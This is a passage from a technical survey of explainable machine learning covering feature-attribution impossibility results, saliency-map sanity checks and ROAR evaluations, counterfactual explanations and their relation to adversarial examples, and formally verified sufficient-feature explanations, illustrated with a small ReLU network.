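The example network is additive, and the part that depends on x₂, −4·ReLU(x₂ − 1) + 8·ReLU(x₂ − 2), is zero at both x₂ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0. Every complete and linear method with baseline (0, 0) therefore gives p the scores (−0.5, 0). p gets the same scores in the simpler network 2 − ReLU(x₁), whose label never depends on x₂. Any rule for inferring from the scores whether raising x₂ can change the label therefore gives the same answer for both networks, and is wrong about one of them.

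Networks that behave identically near p can also have different scores. Adding c·ReLU(0.25 − x₂) to f leaves f unchanged wherever x₂ is at least 0.25, but the score of x₂ at p becomes −0.25c, which can be any number because c is arbitrary.

The theorem covers any rule that infers a network's behaviour near an input from the feature scores. In the worst case, such a rule is no more likely to report the behaviour when it is present than when it is absent, so it does no better than random guessing. The result also applies to identifying spurious features, which happened to occur with a label in the training data, and to working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

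Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether raising x₂ by up to 0.7 changes p's label, we can run the network at steps of 0.1. The seventh run, at x₂ = 1.45, returns label B. Queries can still miss a label change between them, and a question about many features at once can take a great many runs.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing explanations with statistics such as the p-value. They argue that a summary of a function is useful only for answering specific questions. One common misreading they describe is taking a score of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant.

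### Replies and related results

The theorem shows only that scores can be useless. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that an imperfect method is worth using if it does more good than harm. It also points out that SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, recovers the shape of linear and additive models.

The example network supports this defence. If we compute the Shapley value of x₂ for many inputs, with baseline (0, 0), and plot it against x₂, the curve is flat up to x₂ = 1, falls to −4 at x₂ = 2 and returns to 0 at x₂ = 3. The scores for p alone do not show this dip. The points form a single curve because the effect of x₂ does not depend on x₁. When features interact, the points scatter and the plot is harder to read.

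Sarpong and Commey argue that scores are meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients give (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0), because only x₂ changes in the second comparison. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, which would help readers understand why methods often disagree. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But the theorem still applies when these choices are reported, since f and 2 − ReLU(x₁) have the same scores at p with the same stated baseline.

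Other researchers have given up one or both of the theorem's conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but treats completeness as too restrictive. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason for designing a method that satisfies neither condition. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, also satisfies neither, because adding the same constant to all its scores makes no difference. But dropping a condition does not by itself make the scores informative. The plain gradient is not complete either, and it also gives x₂ a score of zero at p.

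Correlated features cause a separate problem. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate networks can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each network then has to differ between networks, so it can't be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Averaging scores over many networks restores stability but leaves such features tied. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of features together.

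*Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, found that saliency maps from networks trained with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.52 ± 0.14. Implementation invariance, which the paper cites as a reason to expect better agreement, applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function, and retrained networks with similar accuracy usually do not. Each map could be right about its own network and still be a poor guide to heart disease.

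*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that gradients and integrated gradients give weight to features with no statistical link to the target. Suppose the target is a signal, x₁ is that signal plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise, so x₂ gets a gradient of −1 although it is unrelated to the signal. The gradient correctly shows that the model uses x₂, but it is misleading if read as evidence that x₂ is related to the signal.

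### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained network. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot explain what the network has learned.

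Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The rank correlation between the scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But maps of the scores' absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or its difference from the baseline, so the black background of a digit scores zero whatever the weights are. Someone judging by eye could easily accept a map from a network with random weights.

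Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a saliency map is reliable. Changing the example network's weights changes its gradient at p, so the gradient map passes, but it still gives x₂ a score of zero. Failing is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. On images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed.

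### Deletion, insertion and retraining

For images, a deletion test removes pixels or patches in order of their scores, highest first, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first. Both tests are usually summarized by the area under the confidence curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

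An image with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may lower the classifier's confidence. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than the lost information.

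The RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) test replaces the pixels with the highest saliency scores in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy suggests that the saliency map is better at identifying pixels useful for classification. The researchers made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

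Removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. On the example network at p, with a noise level of 0.25, both variants rank x₂ first.

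ROAR also has weaknesses. It tests a retrained network instead of the one the map describes. If two pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can give the retrained network extra clues.

ROAR also gives better scores to compact masks, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half of each image as one random rectangle cut accuracy to 28%, while removing half the pixels at random left it at 71%. Neither mask depends on the network. Blurring an existing saliency map cannot add information about the network, but in the 2026 version of the paper, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in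 78 of 81.

This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seem to remove whole objects. Mask shape is a less likely explanation for the poor result of integrated gradients, since a mask of random pixels is about as scattered as a mask can be.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested how the choice of replacement value affects deletion results. The model was a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes, with an accuracy of 57% on 116 test scans. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and three of the methods tested. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. In the last column, the transformer ignores the removed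 patches instead of receiving a replacement value.

| Order of removal | Black | Image's darkest value | White | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

When patches are replaced with black, the best method barely beats a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the transformer ignores the patches instead, all three methods are clearly better than random. The same map can therefore look worthless or useful depending on how the patches are removed.

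The evidence that the replacement changes which method ranks first is weaker. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The paper also reports both 0.412 and 0.445 for another method in the same setting, so small differences in score deserve little weight.

Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, whereas a map made only from attention weights is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over attention maps may therefore come from using a separate map for each class.

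### Tiny changes that alter the map

An attacker can also target the saliency map instead of the label. Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups that have made such attacks. According to Sarpong and Commey, these attacks can produce arbitrary maps while hardly changing the prediction.

Plain gradients are vulnerable to small input changes because they can jump where a hidden unit switches on or off, as the example network's second unit does at x₂ = 1. The gradient is (−1, 0) at (0.5, 0.999) and (−1, −4) at (0.5, 1.001), so x₂ goes from irrelevant to most important. Between these points, f falls by only 0.004 and the label stays A.

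Integrated gradients are steadier here. With baseline (0, 0), the score of x₂ changes only from 0 to −0.004. But a developer can still manipulate the scores by altering the network instead of the input. Adding c·ReLU(0.25 − x₂) can give x₂ any score at p without changing the network's output near p.

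## Counterfactual explanations: the smallest meaningful change

Two of the saliency maps for p give x₂ a score of zero, although raising x₂ by 0.625 changes the label. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. She can understand this without knowing anything about the network's weights.

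### The search and its loss

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions. Given an input x and a desired output y′, they look for a changed input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and d measures the size of the change. In practice, the program minimises over x′, raises λ, and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d they suggest a weighted L1 distance:

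d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper in a feature that varies a lot. They chose L1 because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to follow. The example network shows the difference from other distances:

| Distance | Closest input to p with label B | Size of change | Features changed |
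|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.5, 1.375) | 0.625 | x₂ |
| L2 | (0.647, 1.338) | 0.606 | both |
| L∞ | (1, 1.25) | 0.5 | both |

The first row gives the simplest explanation: if x₂ had been 1.375 instead of 0.75, the label would have been B. The weights can change this answer. If the MAD were 1 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, the weighted distance would be 2.5 for raising x₂ to 1.375, but only 1.5 for raising x₁ to 2.

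The result also depends on where the search starts, as it does for attacks. Suppose we use the plain L1 distance and set y′ to −0.1, just past the boundary. Starting from p, the search raises only x₁, as DeepFool did, and reaches label B at (2, 0.75) when λ is 5, an L1 distance of 1.5 from p. Starting from (0.5, 1.1), where the second unit is on, it reaches (0.5, 1.375) when λ is 1.25, only 0.625 from p. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as alternative explanations.

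### Changes a person can use

A person cannot make every change. If x₂ is fixed, x₁ has to reach 2, so the larger change the solver found is the best one available. If x₂ is fixed and x₁ can only fall, no counterfactual exists, because f never drops below 1.5. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such limits into a gradient search. The program sets the derivative with respect to a fixed feature to zero and moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest allowed one.

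A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that it resembles real inputs with the new label. An applicant who follows the bank's advice should end up looking like people who repaid their loans. Plausibility can conflict with the goal of changing few features, since real features often change together. For instance, more years of education usually come with a higher age.

A single counterfactual explanation may rely on changing something the person cannot change, even though a different change would also flip the classifier's decision. DiCE, a widely used method by Mothilal and colleagues, therefore returns a set of counterfactuals.

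Even a set of counterfactuals may show only some of what a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is evidence that the predictions for them depended on it. None of the counterfactuals for white students changed race, but this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions. Similarly, the change to (0.5, 1.375) does not alter x₁, although x₁ also affects f.

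### Keeping image counterfactuals realistic

Searching over pixels tends to produce an adversarial example, which looks like the original and explains nothing. Penalizing the number of changed pixels does not solve this, and it rules out useful changes such as different lighting, which alters every pixel.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search through a generative model instead. An encoder E turns the image into a short list of numbers z, and a generator G turns such lists back into images. The program repeats the step

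z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

where η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z, until the classifier's score for G(z) reaches the target. Every candidate comes from a generator trained on real images, so it tends to look like one. In one MNIST example, the classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the label became 6.

The loss has no distance term, so only the starting point keeps the change small. The generator also reproduces the original image, x, imperfectly. The final image should therefore be compared with the reconstruction, G(E(x)), because its differences from x include reconstruction errors.

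Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, start from PGD aimed at the desired label. At each step they add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and pass the result to the classifier. This filters out the fine patterns that attacks rely on. They also penalise changes to spurious factors, such as the shape of a traffic sign when its content should decide the label.

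That penalty makes the images more sensible but can hide a fault in the classifier. If the classifier relies on the sign's shape, an engineer needs to see a counterfactual that changes the shape. Requiring realistic counterfactuals can also hide faults. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones.

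### The dispute over adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues described the smallest adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name". They said the two differ in practice because attacks usually spread small changes over many features, and the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that neither sparsity nor real-world possibility distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Su and colleagues fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is a sparse change but explains nothing. Other adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, so they are possible in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that finding a counterfactual and finding an adversarial example are formally equivalent optimisation problems, since both minimise d(x, x′)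 subject to a new label. They attribute the difference to what the features mean, since an applicant understands "income" but a pixel's brightness means nothing on its own.

Meaning determines whether a person can understand a change, but it does not separate explanations from attacks. In a loan example from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This change is an attack, even though the number of pets is as easy to understand as income.

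Freiesleben's own criterion is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He argues that the two concepts must differ because a classifier that never makes a mistake still has counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it is a 9, but has no adversarial examples. By the same criterion, the loan application altered to add pets is adversarial if extra pets do not make anyone a better borrower, because the network is then wrong to approve it.

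He adds a second, lesser difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. If an explanation changed an applicant's gender as well as her salary when changing the salary alone would have sufficed, gender would wrongly appear to be a cause. Altmeyer and colleagues summarise his position as treating adversarial examples as a subset of counterfactuals, but under this second condition an adversarial example that isn't the closest possible is not a counterfactual.

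Misclassification is the best of the proposed criteria where a true label exists, but often there is none. Browne and Swift observe that a loan decision creates the outcome instead of predicting an independent fact. The example network has no true labels either, so the criterion cannot be used to determine whether (0.5, 1.375), a counterfactual for p, is also adversarial.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the algorithms instead of the concepts. Suppose f is linear with weights w, and a search minimises (f(x′) − y′)² plus μ times the squared L2 distance. Its solution changes x by

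δ = (y′ − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + μ)

With y′ = 0 and μ = 0, this formula gives DeepFool's step. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves in the same direction and, with a suitable constant, the same distance. The match is exact only in the limit as μ approaches zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a nonzero μ at which they say the methods coincide, but with that value the formula gives a change that misses the target. In the limit, the change from p ends at (2, 0.75), where DeepFool also stops.

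Their experiments measured whether the methods agree in ranking features by how much each feature changes. The table gives average rank correlations for neural networks on two datasets. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and NAE, an attack, both search through a generative model.

| Attack | COMPAS (bail), Wachter | COMPAS, C-CHVAE | Adult (income), Wachter | Adult, C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
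| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The space a method searches evidently matters more than whether its designers call it an attack or an explanation. But the comparison used L2 distance and let every feature change, so it left out sparsity and actionability, two of the main requirements that distinguish counterfactual methods from attacks in practice.

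Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by the size of the change. They run counterfactual searches while training a network, and treat an unfinished result as an adversarial example as long as no feature has changed by more than ε. This works for training, because the network learns to keep its label under small changes, but it works less well as a general definition. With ε = 0.7, raising p's x₂ by 0.625 would be an attack and raising x₁ by 1.5 an explanation, although both produce label B. Measuring x₂ in units half as large would double its change and turn the attack into an explanation. With ε = 0.3, every input within the limit still has label A, so the "adversarial example" would not change the network's label.

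### Validity is easy to check, minimality is not

A counterfactual is valid if the network gives it the desired label, which we can check with one forward pass. This check does not show whether a smaller change would have been enough. The solver that starts at p gives only an upper bound of 1.5 on the L1 distance from p to label B. The interval certificate for p gives a lower bound of 0.5, because L1 distance is never smaller than L∞ distance. We can find the exact distance, 0.625, by solving a linear program in each of the six activation regions and taking the smallest result.

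Larger networks have too many regions for this. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review known limits, including that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterfactual within a given distance of the input is NP-complete. They also prove that the minimum of Wachter's loss is hard to approximate when all features are binary, even with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the number of units and p(n) is any polynomial.

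The factor can be so large because the weight on distance can be tiny. Suppose a network counts the false clauses of a 3-SAT puzzle, and the desired output is 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the best loss is only the weighted distance, which a small enough weight brings close to zero. Otherwise, the loss is at least 1. An algorithm with any such guarantee would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. The difficulty in this construction is finding any valid counterfactual, however distant. For closeness, the review cites a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 distance within a factor of about ln n of the smallest.

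Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored. But the 3-SAT network used earlier to show that verification is hard has continuous inputs, and finding the closest counterfactual to the centre of its input box in L∞ distance would solve the puzzle. This already rules out a fast exact method for that distance in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues suggest that users often settle for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the closest one.

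### After the network is retrained

A bank may retrain its network before an applicant raises her income. The closest counterfactual is fragile because it lies on the boundary. If retraining added 0.1 to f everywhere, (0.5, 1.375) would return to label A. Raising x₂ to 1.5 requires a change of 0.75 instead of 0.625, but f is then −0.5, so the label stays B for any uniform increase in f up to 0.5.

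Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested this on four datasets with small neural networks. They made 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including new starting weights, resampled data and small random shifts in the parameters. On average across the eight kinds, 52% to 68% of valid Wachter counterfactuals stayed valid, depending on the dataset. Yet even the most disruptive kind of change altered only about 5% of the networks' predictions on ordinary test inputs.

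The table gives results for HELOC, a credit dataset. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the MAD.

| Method | How it chooses | Still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | smallest change found | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest neighbour | closest suitable training example | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | survives sampled parameter shifts | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| RNCE | certified against all small parameter shifts | 99.2% | 0.948 |
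| RobX, balanced | moves toward a stable training example | 100.0% | 0.959 |

More robust counterfactuals are usually farther from the input, but APΔS found counterfactuals that were both more robust and closer than those from Wachter's method. The Wachter search therefore often missed the smallest change, as it also does from p.

APΔS certifies its counterfactuals only against small parameter shifts. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of them survived such shifts, but only 11% survived training from new starting weights. RNCE's counterfactuals survived most retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, not to the certificate. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) also offers a guarantee for a stated size of model change. To rely on such a guarantee, a bank has to know in advance how much its next model will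 differ.

### Plausibility scores and studies with people

Altmeyer and colleagues measure implausibility by the average L1 distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the desired class. Their method trains the network to score real examples of a class above counterfactuals generated for it. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced implausibility by 59% on a synthetic dataset of circles, by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets, and by 6% on MNIST, with no significant change on the fourth tabular dataset. The reduction of "up to 90%" in the paper's introduction is for the circles dataset on a second measure. When some features were held fixed, the changes needed to reach a counterfactual became 18% smaller on average, but 18% larger on credit-card data and 35% larger on MNIST.

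An average distance can be misleading. If half the real examples have a value of 0 and half have 10, a counterfactual at 5 has the same average distance to them as one at 0, although no real example is near 5.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven automated scores with the judgments of 167 people, who rated 85 counterfactuals for tree-based classifiers for qualities such as being understandable and satisfying. Only one score correlated significantly with the overall ratings, at r = 0.307. It compares a counterfactual's distance from real examples of its new class with its distance from real examples of other classes. The other six, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

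Even the direction of that one correlation is uncertain. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before the analysis. If it wasn't reversed, higher scores went with worse ratings. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations within each dataset, but a score would need to correlate that strongly with human judgment to be a useful substitute for it.

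Ratings also do not measure what people learn. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) found that people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones in an abstract task. Such tests are rare. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any user evaluation.

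In their own study, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Each person saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range for each feature. Only the ranges improved estimates significantly compared with no explanation; the improvement with single counterfactuals was not significant (p = 0.079).

Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. People who saw ranges also chose to rely on the model more often, as long as they had all the information about the house. In a separate task, participants predicted the model's output for new houses without seeing an explanation. None of the three groups that had seen explanations earlier did significantly better than the group that had seen none.

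## Feature explanations that come with a proof

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the label. A sufficient-feature explanation instead lists features that, if held at their current values, keep the label the same however the other features vary within a stated limit. This claim covers every input in a region, so a verifier can prove it.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

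Fixing every feature always guarantees the label, because it leaves only the original input. A useful explanation is minimal, meaning that freeing any one of its features would allow the label to change. A minimal explanation is not always the smallest possible. In a three-feature example from Boumazouza and colleagues, fixing the second and third features is minimal, although fixing the first alone would also be enough.

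The counterpart is a contrastive set, a minimal set of features that can flip the label when they change within the limit and all the others stay fixed.

Take p = (0.5, 0.75) in the example network, with an L∞ limit of 0.7. If x₂ stays at 0.75, f = 2 − ReLU(x₁), which is at least 0.8 because x₁ cannot exceed 1.2. Fixing x₂ therefore guarantees label A. If x₁ stays at 0.5, x₂ can rise to 1.45, where f = −0.3 and the label is B. The only minimal explanation is {x₂}, whereas all the weight in the gradient at p is on x₁.

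But the proof shows only that x₁ cannot change the label while x₂ stays at 0.75. Elsewhere in the box it can. At x₂ = 1.25, the label is A when x₁ is below 1 and B when it is above.

Other limits give other answers:

| L∞ limit | Contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | the empty set |
| from 0.5 to just below 0.625 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| from 0.625 to just below 1.5 | {x₂} | {x₂} |
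| 1.5 or more, including the whole domain | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

The thresholds are distances from p to label B. The L∞ distance is 0.5, the distance straight up is 0.625, and the distance straight to the right is 1.5.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, gave the general definitions for a distance limit. They remark that the number of explanations never falls as the limit grows, but here it falls from two to one at a limit of 0.625. The collection of all feature sets that can flip the label, minimal or not, never shrinks as the limit grows.

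### The hitting-set duality

In every row of the table, each sufficient set shares a feature with each contrastive set, as it must. If two such sets shared none, all the features in the contrastive set would be free, and changing them could flip the label.

A hitting set contains at least one feature from every set in a collection. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. Fixing the features in a hitting set of the contrastive sets is enough to guarantee the label, because if the label could still flip, the free features would include a whole contrastive set that the hitting set had missed.

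The idea comes from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applied it to classifiers without referring to any particular input. Its explanations are combinations of feature values that guarantee a label for every input containing them, and its counterexamples are combinations that guarantee a different label. An explanation and a counterexample must give different values to at least one feature; otherwise one input could contain both and would need two labels. In the example network, x₂ = 2 guarantees label B whatever x₁ is, and x₁ = 2.5 guarantees it whatever x₂ is. Any combination that guarantees A must therefore specify both features.

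A year later, *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) gave the version for a single input, and Huang and Marques-Silva extended it to distance limits.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrated the duality with a small network that distinguishes 5s from 6s in black-and-white images. For one image of a 5, they let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. They found 20 explanations, each consisting of a single pixel that, if left unchanged, was enough to keep the label 5. They also found one counterexample, an adversarial example in which all 20 pixels change to white and the label becomes 6.

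More generally, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that an adversarial example changing a given number of features exists if and only if some set of that many features can flip the label. Every successful attack therefore narrows down the possible explanations, because a sufficient set must fix at least one of the features that the attack changed. PGD's input (1.2, 1.45) changes both features of p, so it rules out only the empty set. The input (0.5, 1.375), found by bisection along a vertical line, changes only x₂, so x₂ must belong to every sufficient explanation for limits of 0.625 or more.

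This gives a way to find the smallest explanation, not just a minimal one. The program collects the feature sets that attacks have changed, computes their smallest hitting set, and asks the verifier whether fixing it is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier's counterexample supplies another set to hit. At p with limit 0.7, the steps could be:

1. The input (1.2, 1.45) gives the set {x₁, x₂}. Both {x₁} and {x₂} hit it, and the program tries {x₁}.
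2. With x₁ fixed, the verifier finds (0.5, 1.45), which adds the set {x₂}.
3. The smallest hitting set is now {x₂}, and the verifier proves that fixing it is sufficient.

Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this approach is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly. Attacks that change few features help most because they leave fewer candidates. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) generates such attacks in batches for text classifiers.

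### Freeing one feature at a time

Most programs settle for a minimal explanation and use the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its present value.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether any input in the enlarged region has another label.
3. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds one, fix the feature again.
4. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

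One pass over the features is enough, because if freeing a feature allows the label to change, freeing others later only enlarges the region, which still contains the input with the other label. The number of queries therefore equals the number of features.

At limit 0.6, the explanation depends on which feature the program tests first. If it starts with x₁, it can free x₁, because f stays at 0.9 or more. It then has to keep x₂, because freeing both features allows the corner (1.1, 1.35), where f = −0.5, so the explanation is {x₂}. If it starts with x₂, it can free x₂, because f stays at 0.1 or more, and the explanation is {x₁}. A program can't test each feature separately and free every one that passes, because both would pass here, and freeing both allows label B.

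An attack cannot replace the verifier in step 2. At limit 0.7, PGD started at p never moves x₂, so it would find no change of label in either test. The algorithm would then free both features and wrongly return the empty set.

Heuristic methods that check sufficiency on samples carry a similar risk. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. Anchors returned sufficient sets for 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images, and SIS did worse on all three. These results show that the methods' output can't replace a proof, though the comparison is somewhat harsh because both are designed to find nearly sufficient sets, and Anchors takes only about a second per image.

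If the verifier runs out of time on a query, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature fixed. The final set of fixed features is still sufficient, though it may not be minimal.

Other people can check sufficiency and minimality separately. They can check sufficiency with one verification query that fixes the listed features and leaves the rest free. For minimality, they need a witness for each listed feature, which is an input with another label that changes only that feature and the free ones. For {x₂} at limit 0.7, the bound f ≥ 0.8 proves sufficiency and the input (0.5, 1.45) proves minimality.

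### From twenty units to 230,000

According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier exact methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. The two used a verifier to answer the queries and computed explanations for 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each explanation took five queries, one for each input, while explaining the classification of an MNIST image would take 784.

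*VeriX* (2022) applied the deletion algorithm to images, testing one pixel at a time. Its successor VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tries to free a large batch of pixels in one query and halves the batch if that fails. This is sound because the verifier lets all the pixels in the batch vary together. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) reran both strategies with the same verifier and testing order. For an MNIST network with 20 ReLUs, testing pixels one by one took 183 seconds per image, and testing them in batches took 65 seconds. Both strategies gave explanations of 71 pixels on average.

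The order in which features are tested matters more for size. On traffic signs, with another 20-ReLU network, explanations averaged 737 features with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s. VeriX+ first tests the features that, when varied alone, can lower the predicted class's logit only slightly, because it can probably leave them out of the explanation.

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. They merge hidden units that behave alike over the region and replace the output with a range guaranteed to contain the original output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the small network is then sufficient for the original. For example, the third hidden unit is always off in the 0.7 box around p, so a program can drop it without any error. If the small network fails a query, the program runs the original network on the counterexample. If the original network's label changes, the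 feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and retries.

This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 on traffic signs. With a 100-second limit, the MNIST explanations had 204 pixels instead of 409. They were smaller only because the method is faster, since both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end.

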